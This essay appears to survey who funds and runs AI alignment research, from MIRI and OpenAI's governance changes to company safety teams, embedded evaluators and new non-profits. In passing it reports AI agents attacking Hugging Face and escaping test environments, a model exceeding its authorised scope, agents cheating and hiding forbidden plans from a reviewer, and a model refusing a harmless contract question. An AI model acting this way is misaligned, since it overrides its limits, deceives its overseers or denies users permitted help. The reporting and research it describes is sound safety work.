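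CHAI is safer than a charity in one respect, because its university can keep paying professors when donations fall. But the university can also close a centre that donors want to keep. Anyone funding a university group would be wise to ask who controls its hiring before asking how much money it needs.

### What the record can and can't settle

A sceptic could conclude that small independent groups cannot solve alignment without access to frontier models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* comes close to this view, arguing that "you can't solve alignment utterly disconnected from actual ML systems". MIRI's mathematical work was disconnected from such systems, and no developer is known to use it in training. ARC's evaluators had their greatest influence after companies gave them models to test.

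But lack of access doesn't explain the failure of MIRI's second programme very well. MIRI was trying to replace the technology behind frontier models, so access to OpenAI's models would have helped little. It bet that someone could develop a different kind of AI in time, and the companies went ahead with the kind they had.

The groups' defenders can answer, with good evidence, that the groups framed the problem that companies and governments now work on. The Future of Life Institute's *Research survey*, an early guide for grant applicants, credits both Russell and MIRI with contributing to its research agenda. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, and four co-authors coined the term "deceptive alignment" for the possibility that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue another goal later. Hubinger later joined Anthropic, where he has built models with hidden goals to study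 this possibility.

Defenders also say the work never had enough funding to have a chance of success. The 2023 essay estimates that about 300 researchers worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on AI in general. It argues that such a small effort could not have built GPT-4 either, so the failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

This argument is more persuasive about the field than about MIRI. In 2018 Soares wrote that money was less of a constraint than it had been. In 2020, when the second programme failed, MIRI had its largest team, spent over $7 million, and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. More money might have bought more attempts, but by then its leaders lacked a plan they believed in.

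Based on the record of small groups, donors have reason to fund them to pose neglected problems and test other people's models. That record is much weaker evidence of what a large independent group could do. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, more than twenty times what MIRI spent in 2025, will be a better test of whether a lack of money held back alignment theory.

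## OpenAI: a donor-funded laboratory that became a company

OpenAI also began as a non-profit funded by donations. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, wanted a leading AI laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its December announcement, OpenAI (2015) named backers who had committed $1 billion and argued that researchers free of financial obligations could focus better on benefiting people. It said it would encourage them to publish and would share any patents with the world.

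### A billion dollars in pledges

According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. The non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly a seventh of what it had announced. This account isn't neutral, because OpenAI published it to answer a lawsuit from Musk and chose which emails to include.

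In early 2017 the founders tried to work out how much computing power it would take to build AGI, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to own a majority of the company, control the board initially and be chief executive, and he withheld his donations during the negotiations. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered the salaries. Musk left in February 2018.

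OpenAI raised just under $50 million that year, half its goal, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report on their 2026 trial. The major donors included Moskovitz's foundation and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, so OpenAI shared some wealthy backers with the small alignment groups.

The donations to OpenAI totaled less than Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution. That money would have paid for years of alignment theory, but OpenAI wanted to build AGI itself, in competition with Google.

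### Profits with a ceiling

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The non-profit would own anything above that. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

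OpenAI (2019) described several other safeguards. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their money. The company also had to follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Under the Charter, if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

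At the time OpenAI had about 100 staff and said it was focusing on research rather than commercial products. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no contradiction, because OpenAI could refuse to license anything that would harm the mission (Fortune (2019)). That October Altman predicted that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian (2019)). Microsoft promised another $10 billion in early 2023. Axios' *Why OpenAI burns through billions* (2024) described a need for "successive mountains of dollars", largely for chips, electricity and data.

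### The board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Altman was back within a week. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board and the other three, including Sutskever, left.

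McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, find both promise and limits in this episode. The directors answered to the mission instead of shareholders and were willing to endanger the company, but they could not make researchers stay. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and funding, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory in-house.

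The attempt to remove Altman showed that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when the staff and the main investor take his side. It doesn't clearly test whether a charity can stop a dangerous release, because the board did not publicly accuse Altman of a particular safety failure.

### The Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Most of the existing alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leike's approach was to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people judge other AI, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. The team planned to test its methods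 by deliberately building misaligned models and checking whether it could detect them.

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023. Its first author was Collin Burns, who later led CAISI for a few days. People supervising a superhuman system would be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student. Nobody had a superhuman system to study, so the researchers used a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student.

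They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of it on correct answers. In an invented example, if the small model scored 60%, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, then training on the flawed labels would have recovered half the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

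The students consistently beat their teachers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older, typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own answers where they differed from the teacher's. But when the student had to predict which answers people would prefer, a task based on ChatGPT's training, simple training recovered only about a tenth. Burns and his colleagues concluded that human feedback might work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

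"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that its experiments, in which GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels, differ from the real problem of humans supervising a more capable model. A future model will have read enormous amounts of human writing, so it may find human errors much easier to imitate than GPT-4 found GPT-2's. It could then learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes instead of doing what they meant.

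### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, spread over four years. Computing power it secured later didn't count. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 in total, or 5 a year if OpenAI divided them evenly. If the company was using 500 units a year by the end, the team's share would be 1%.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI did not keep even this limited promise and never allocated the computing power. The company had published no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not have checked.

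In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into its four-year programme. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. The same month, Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the condition, but until then its researchers had a strong financial reason not to disclose problems.

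OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic that August. Two smaller groups with related names also closed. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, closed in October 2024. Mission Alignment, which mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, closed in February 2026.

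Alignment research continued at OpenAI. In June 2024 the company published work, begun under Superalignment, that separated GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns that people could try to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI promised to invest "significantly more" in intervening when models misbehave. But alignment research no longer has a single team with a public deadline and a stated share of the computing power, so outsiders have a harder time telling when OpenAI gives other work priority.

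### Two attorneys general renegotiate the charity

Investors had grown impatient with the capped-profit structure. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have lost control of the business and run charitable programmes in health, education and science. But OpenAI was incorporated as a charity in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. A coalition that grew to more than 60 organisations campaigned against the plan, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.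 In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

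The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the mission or in who controls the company.

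The public lost the profit caps. In return, the Foundation received its shares and a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics who include a former employee, explains that outsiders can't tell whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed the old caps or the terms of the warrant. OpenAI had also once reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern, but under the new deal Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

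The same critics still consider the result much better than the December plan. The attorneys general were the only outside safeguard that changed what OpenAI did, and they had that power only because the founders had chosen to set OpenAI up as a charity.

### Would the new controls work?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is an obvious counterexample, though he returned in less than a week.

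His worry is more persuasive about the new boards. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation, but that would still leave six people supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that part-time committee members cannot oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff, and that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

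Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any year. While the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, removing a director without its support would take about nine tenths of all the other shares. That fraction falls whenever the company issues new shares to outsiders, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

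Ownership by a foundation can work. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to Denmark, where foundations own many ordinary businesses. Studies generally find that these firms perform about as well as others, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence about their social effects. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest that governments could appoint one or two directors to AI companies, which would at least give each board someone whom neither management nor investors had chosen.

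Courts have not settled whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether they were justified (Fortune (2026)).

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the safety terms. The models were still being tested, so the power to halt a release would not have stopped them. The committee also has authority over development, but to prevent the attack it would have had to notice the weak test environment beforehand. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and announced stronger controls. The suit relies on a state law against unfair or fraudulent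 business practices, which also applies to companies that are not controlled by a charity.

### The country's richest charity

The OpenAI non-profit reported assets of $14.7 million in its tax filing for 2024. A year later its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), citing the New York Times. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave away about $41 million in 2025. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, though it had owned the shares for only two months.

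In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), committed the Foundation to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", without giving a timetable or saying how the money would be split. Resilience means helping society withstand and recover from the damage AI might do, much as seat belts and better roads made cars safer. It could include some alignment research along with many other kinds of work.

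If the Foundation spent 1% of its holdings on alignment each year, that would be about $1.7 billion, roughly four times Fox's upper estimate of what the whole world spends. But its wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, which could lose value if a grantee discovered a serious flaw in OpenAI's models.

### Did alignment need the capital?

OpenAI has consistently defended becoming a company by arguing that donations could not pay for AGI. Its documents from 2019 and 2024 make this argument about building AGI in general, but it also applies to alignment, since somebody has to pay for the frontier models that researchers need. The weak-to-strong experiment supports the argument because its researchers needed to retrain GPT-4 as a student model, which few people outside OpenAI could have done in 2023.

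OpenAI's earlier record is less favourable to the argument. Its researchers helped develop training on human preferences in 2017 and proposed debate in 2018, while donations still funded OpenAI. Capital became important when the company applied human feedback to large language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That finding helped make ChatGPT possible, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fund the work.

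The capital therefore bought access to frontier models and a direct route into products, but it didn't guarantee alignment researchers much of the money or computing power. The Superalignment team was short of computing power even though Microsoft had promised OpenAI $10 billion, and the non-profit that controlled OpenAI did not prevent the shortage.

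## Alignment research inside competing companies

The main argument for letting companies lead is that their researchers have access to frontier models, as OpenAI's did. They can study a model before the public knows it exists, retrain it, and ask the engineers who built it why it behaves as it does. If they find a fix, their employer can put it into the next release without waiting for a regulator or a standards committee. Frontier companies also own or rent the largest computers and pay salaries that universities and governments struggle to match.

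### An early argument for company leadership

Jade Leung made a similar argument in a 2018 talk, when she was helping to lead GovAI, a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She thought that companies should lead, at least in the early years, on AI governance, meaning the norms, processes and institutions that steer the development of AI.

She argued that governments write laws as though technology stood still, and that they have too little expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading. They either restrict the technology early out of fear or do too little too late. Their authority also stops at their borders. Companies see new results as they happen, employ people who understand them, and already operate in many countries.

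Leung assumed only that companies pursue profit, and argued that this could push them towards safety. A company that behaves well early may avoid clumsy regulation later, and one that offends the public can lose customers and staff. No company can make money if the markets it sells to collapse. She gave the example of firms that make DNA to order, which voluntarily started screening their customers for malicious uses a couple of years before the US government adopted the practice as policy.

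She also said that companies could not do the job alone, because they cannot pass laws and independent groups are often better at checking whether they keep their promises. When an audience member objected that AI laboratories are not democratic, she replied that people might accept this in exchange for faster and better-designed rules. But she admitted she had not worked out what anyone could do if the companies went wrong. A reader of the transcript accused her of comparing idealised companies with a caricature of regulation. A government can set broad principles and let experts write the detailed rules, or make senior executives legally responsible for safety.

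Leung then worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She later became chief technology officer of UK AISI, and in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She had always said that governments would be needed too, so these moves don't show that she changed her mind. But UK AISI had begun to acquire the in-house expertise that she had said governments lacked.

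Her argument works better for alignment research than for governance, because research depends heavily on expertise and access, which companies have. Companies lack the power to make anyone obey, but research doesn't require it.

### What company teams have contributed

Company teams developed several widely used alignment methods, including training on human preferences and constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. Universities have also contributed methods, such as direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences that came from Stanford in 2023.

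Google DeepMind has published one of the fullest accounts of how a company plans to approach alignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misalignment. They want to train models to be aligned, using methods such as debate, and to limit the damage if that training fails. For the second, the company would treat a model like an employee who might be untrustworthy, restricting what it can reach, monitoring what it does and investigating anything suspicious.

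The second line of defence, which researchers call control, is closer to use than the first. Shah and colleagues present their approach as a research agenda with many open problems. They also set aside "structural risks", which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems when no single one is clearly at fault. The plan therefore covers what a single careful developer could do, but not how competition might affect that developer.

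### Having AI do the research

Companies may also have an advantage in labour if AI systems can do alignment research. Jan Leike planned to use AI for this at OpenAI, and he has continued to pursue that plan at Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, he contributed to an experiment in which AI agents studied how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

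In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, out of small models that anyone can download.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
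| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
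| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Four other agents began by surveying the published research. Each of the five then proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They could read one another's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to copy the behaviour of Claude or any other stronger model, or to train on the test questions. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

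A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 85% gained 45 of a possible 60 points, a score of 75%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

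Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so comparing the agents with the human average makes their lead look larger.

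Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Scores vary by chance, so the best of 150 is partly due to luck. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues prefer to read the results as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

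The price makes that arrangement attractive. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but the agents still relied heavily on published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique, and on power seeking, most used the preference method from Stanford. If universities and non-profits stopped publishing new methods, the agents would have less to build on.

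It is also unclear how much of this experiment had to be done inside a company. Chen and colleagues used small public models and released their code, so a university group could repeat the work by paying for access to Claude.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures. The released model scored 72%. Anthropic calculated that the winning solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, because Sonnet 5 had to improve only the ten behaviours in the audit and chose its winner by the audit score, while Anthropic's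 normal training has to prepare a product for everything its users might do.

### What the benchmarks can miss

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

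Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go badly wrong even if the agents never tried to deceive anyone. All four authors were at UK AISI when they published the paper, three months before the Anthropic experiment.

Under one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before using a new generation, somebody has to estimate how likely it is to be pursuing hidden aims. It would be unsafe to test this by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much this evidence reveals about the new system. Experts may disagree, and people's judgement on such questions may be wrong in consistent ways.

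Combining results from several tests creates another problem, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if the same AI system designed all three with the same blind spot, they could all miss it once in ten. Researchers who assumed the errors were unrelated would then be far too confident in the combined result, even if they had measured each test's accuracy correctly.

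Human researchers make mistakes like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And they may produce more research than people can check, or arguments that people can't follow. In most sciences later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment a company might already have released the system by then.

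According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), outside investigators had so much material to review after the attack on Hugging Face that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Bowkis and colleagues argue mainly from theory and don't measure how many more errors would escape reviewers. Their argument doesn't contradict the Anthropic experiment. Chen and colleagues cite their paper and chose failures with public benchmarks partly because such work is safer to automate. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. Their paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's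 blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualifier.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that companies can soon make faster progress on misbehaviour they know how to measure, but weak evidence that they can do the same for hidden aims in systems more capable than their supervisors. A company in a hurry to release a model would also have a reason not to look too hard for flaws in a reassuring assessment.

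### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026 by dropping its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy centers on published safety plans and risk reports.

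One reasonable defence of this change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take its place at the frontier, and Anthropic could lose the models and income that its alignment research depends on. But every company that isn't clearly ahead could make the same argument, so at most one company would ever have to stop, and only while it had a comfortable lead, when a pause would harm it least.

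Google DeepMind also made its commitments conditional, writing in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Both companies were in effect describing a collective problem that neither could solve alone, the kind of problem Leung had expected companies to be good at solving.

### The pauses of 2026

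Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work six months after Anthropic changed its policy. They did so after their models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems.

OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*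 (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model weeks before its release is the best evidence so far that a frontier company will give up income for safety. No regulator ordered it, and OpenAI's competitors were still releasing new models. The decision also shows the value of having the people who find a problem work for the company that controls the release.

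Leung's account explains the decision without assuming that OpenAI cares more about safety than other companies do. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits, and another break-in would have brought more bad publicity while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Profit and safety therefore favored the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that the company's researchers suspected of hiding its aims. Outsiders might not learn that the company had faced such a choice.

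The companies also paused in response to harm that had already occurred. They decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, so a pause of this kind depends on managers willing to order one.

### Outside evaluators on the inside

Outsiders could learn more about such decisions if they worked inside the companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies later made a looser promise of outside assessment in the White House accord.

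By mid-October, Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

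Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less convincing. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, including having no shares in the company under evaluation. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it would still risk losing a customer.

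OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
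- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

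Some of these conditions are reasonable. For example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

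Even so, this falls short of the access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is keeping its own safety commitments, which was the main reason for embedding evaluators. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step. Mother Jones is harsher and objects to OpenAI having the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but it takes the terms it criticises largely from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

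In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was the way they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which matters whoever is right, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

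Embedded evaluation is oversight rather than alignment research, but it could make bad news easier to publish, because METR can now reveal a problem at Anthropic that the company would prefer to keep quiet. However, both companies volunteered for these arrangements and could end them.

### A company with only one product

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure in a different way. In June 2024, a month after he resigned from OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence, which describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. By October 2026, it had raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*).

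Safe Superintelligence has no chatbot to sell, so it doesn't have to divide its computing power between researchers and paying customers, as Leike complained that OpenAI did. Its investors have accepted a long wait, but they still expect to make money, and their return depends on the company building a superintelligence. Pressure from investors could be greatest when the company has a system that might be ready and has to decide whether it is safe.

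OpenAI began with a similar hope but needed more money. Safe Superintelligence has far more money than OpenAI had then, but it must compete with companies that earn billions from their products. It also has less reason than a non-profit to share a successful alignment method, since that method could be the most valuable thing it owns. It did not sign the White House accord, although Nvidia did.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. has about fifty times as much funding as Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution, but that money has to pay for building the system as well as aligning it. Because the company's only product is "safe superintelligence", it can describe almost any of its spending as safety research.

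## Resolution and LawZero: large non-profits founded in 2025 and 2026

Two new non-profits have far more money than MIRI ever had and, unlike Safe Superintelligence, no investors expecting a return. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He wants to replace the usual way of training AI. A year later, Irving and other researchers from UK AISI and the theory group Timaeus launched Resolution, which they want to use to work out which ways of training AI people can trust.

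### Reasons for confidence before training

Companies mostly align a model by training it, watching what it does, and correcting what they don't like. Resolution calls this "essentially reactive", because nobody can tell in advance when a correction will fail. Its founders want good reasons to expect safe behaviour before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

Tom Reed interviewed Irving about this for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026. Irving's main worry was that all the evidence so far comes from models that people can still supervise. He compared the problem to training a program to play Go against one weak opponent. It learns habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A person judging a superhuman system would be like the weak opponent, so the system might get better at winning approval and worse at the task.

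AlphaGo's developers had similar trouble when their program looked superhuman against copies of itself but lost to a person. They adjusted the training and tried again. Irving thinks companies can keep doing this with capabilities, because a failure produces a weak model and somebody eventually notices. But there may be no second attempt if alignment fails in a superintelligent system.

Reed suggested that more capable models should be better at applying what they have learned to new situations. Irving replied that a recent Claude model had refused to help with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This single anecdote shows that current models still draw some wrong lessons from training, but it is weak evidence about whether stronger ones will.

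Under Resolution's plan, researchers start with a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a training method would work on it. They then test the answer on small neural networks, in experiments designed to reproduce the same difficulty, and revise the theory if the results don't match it. AI agents will do much of the proving and testing, while people choose which questions and definitions to pursue.

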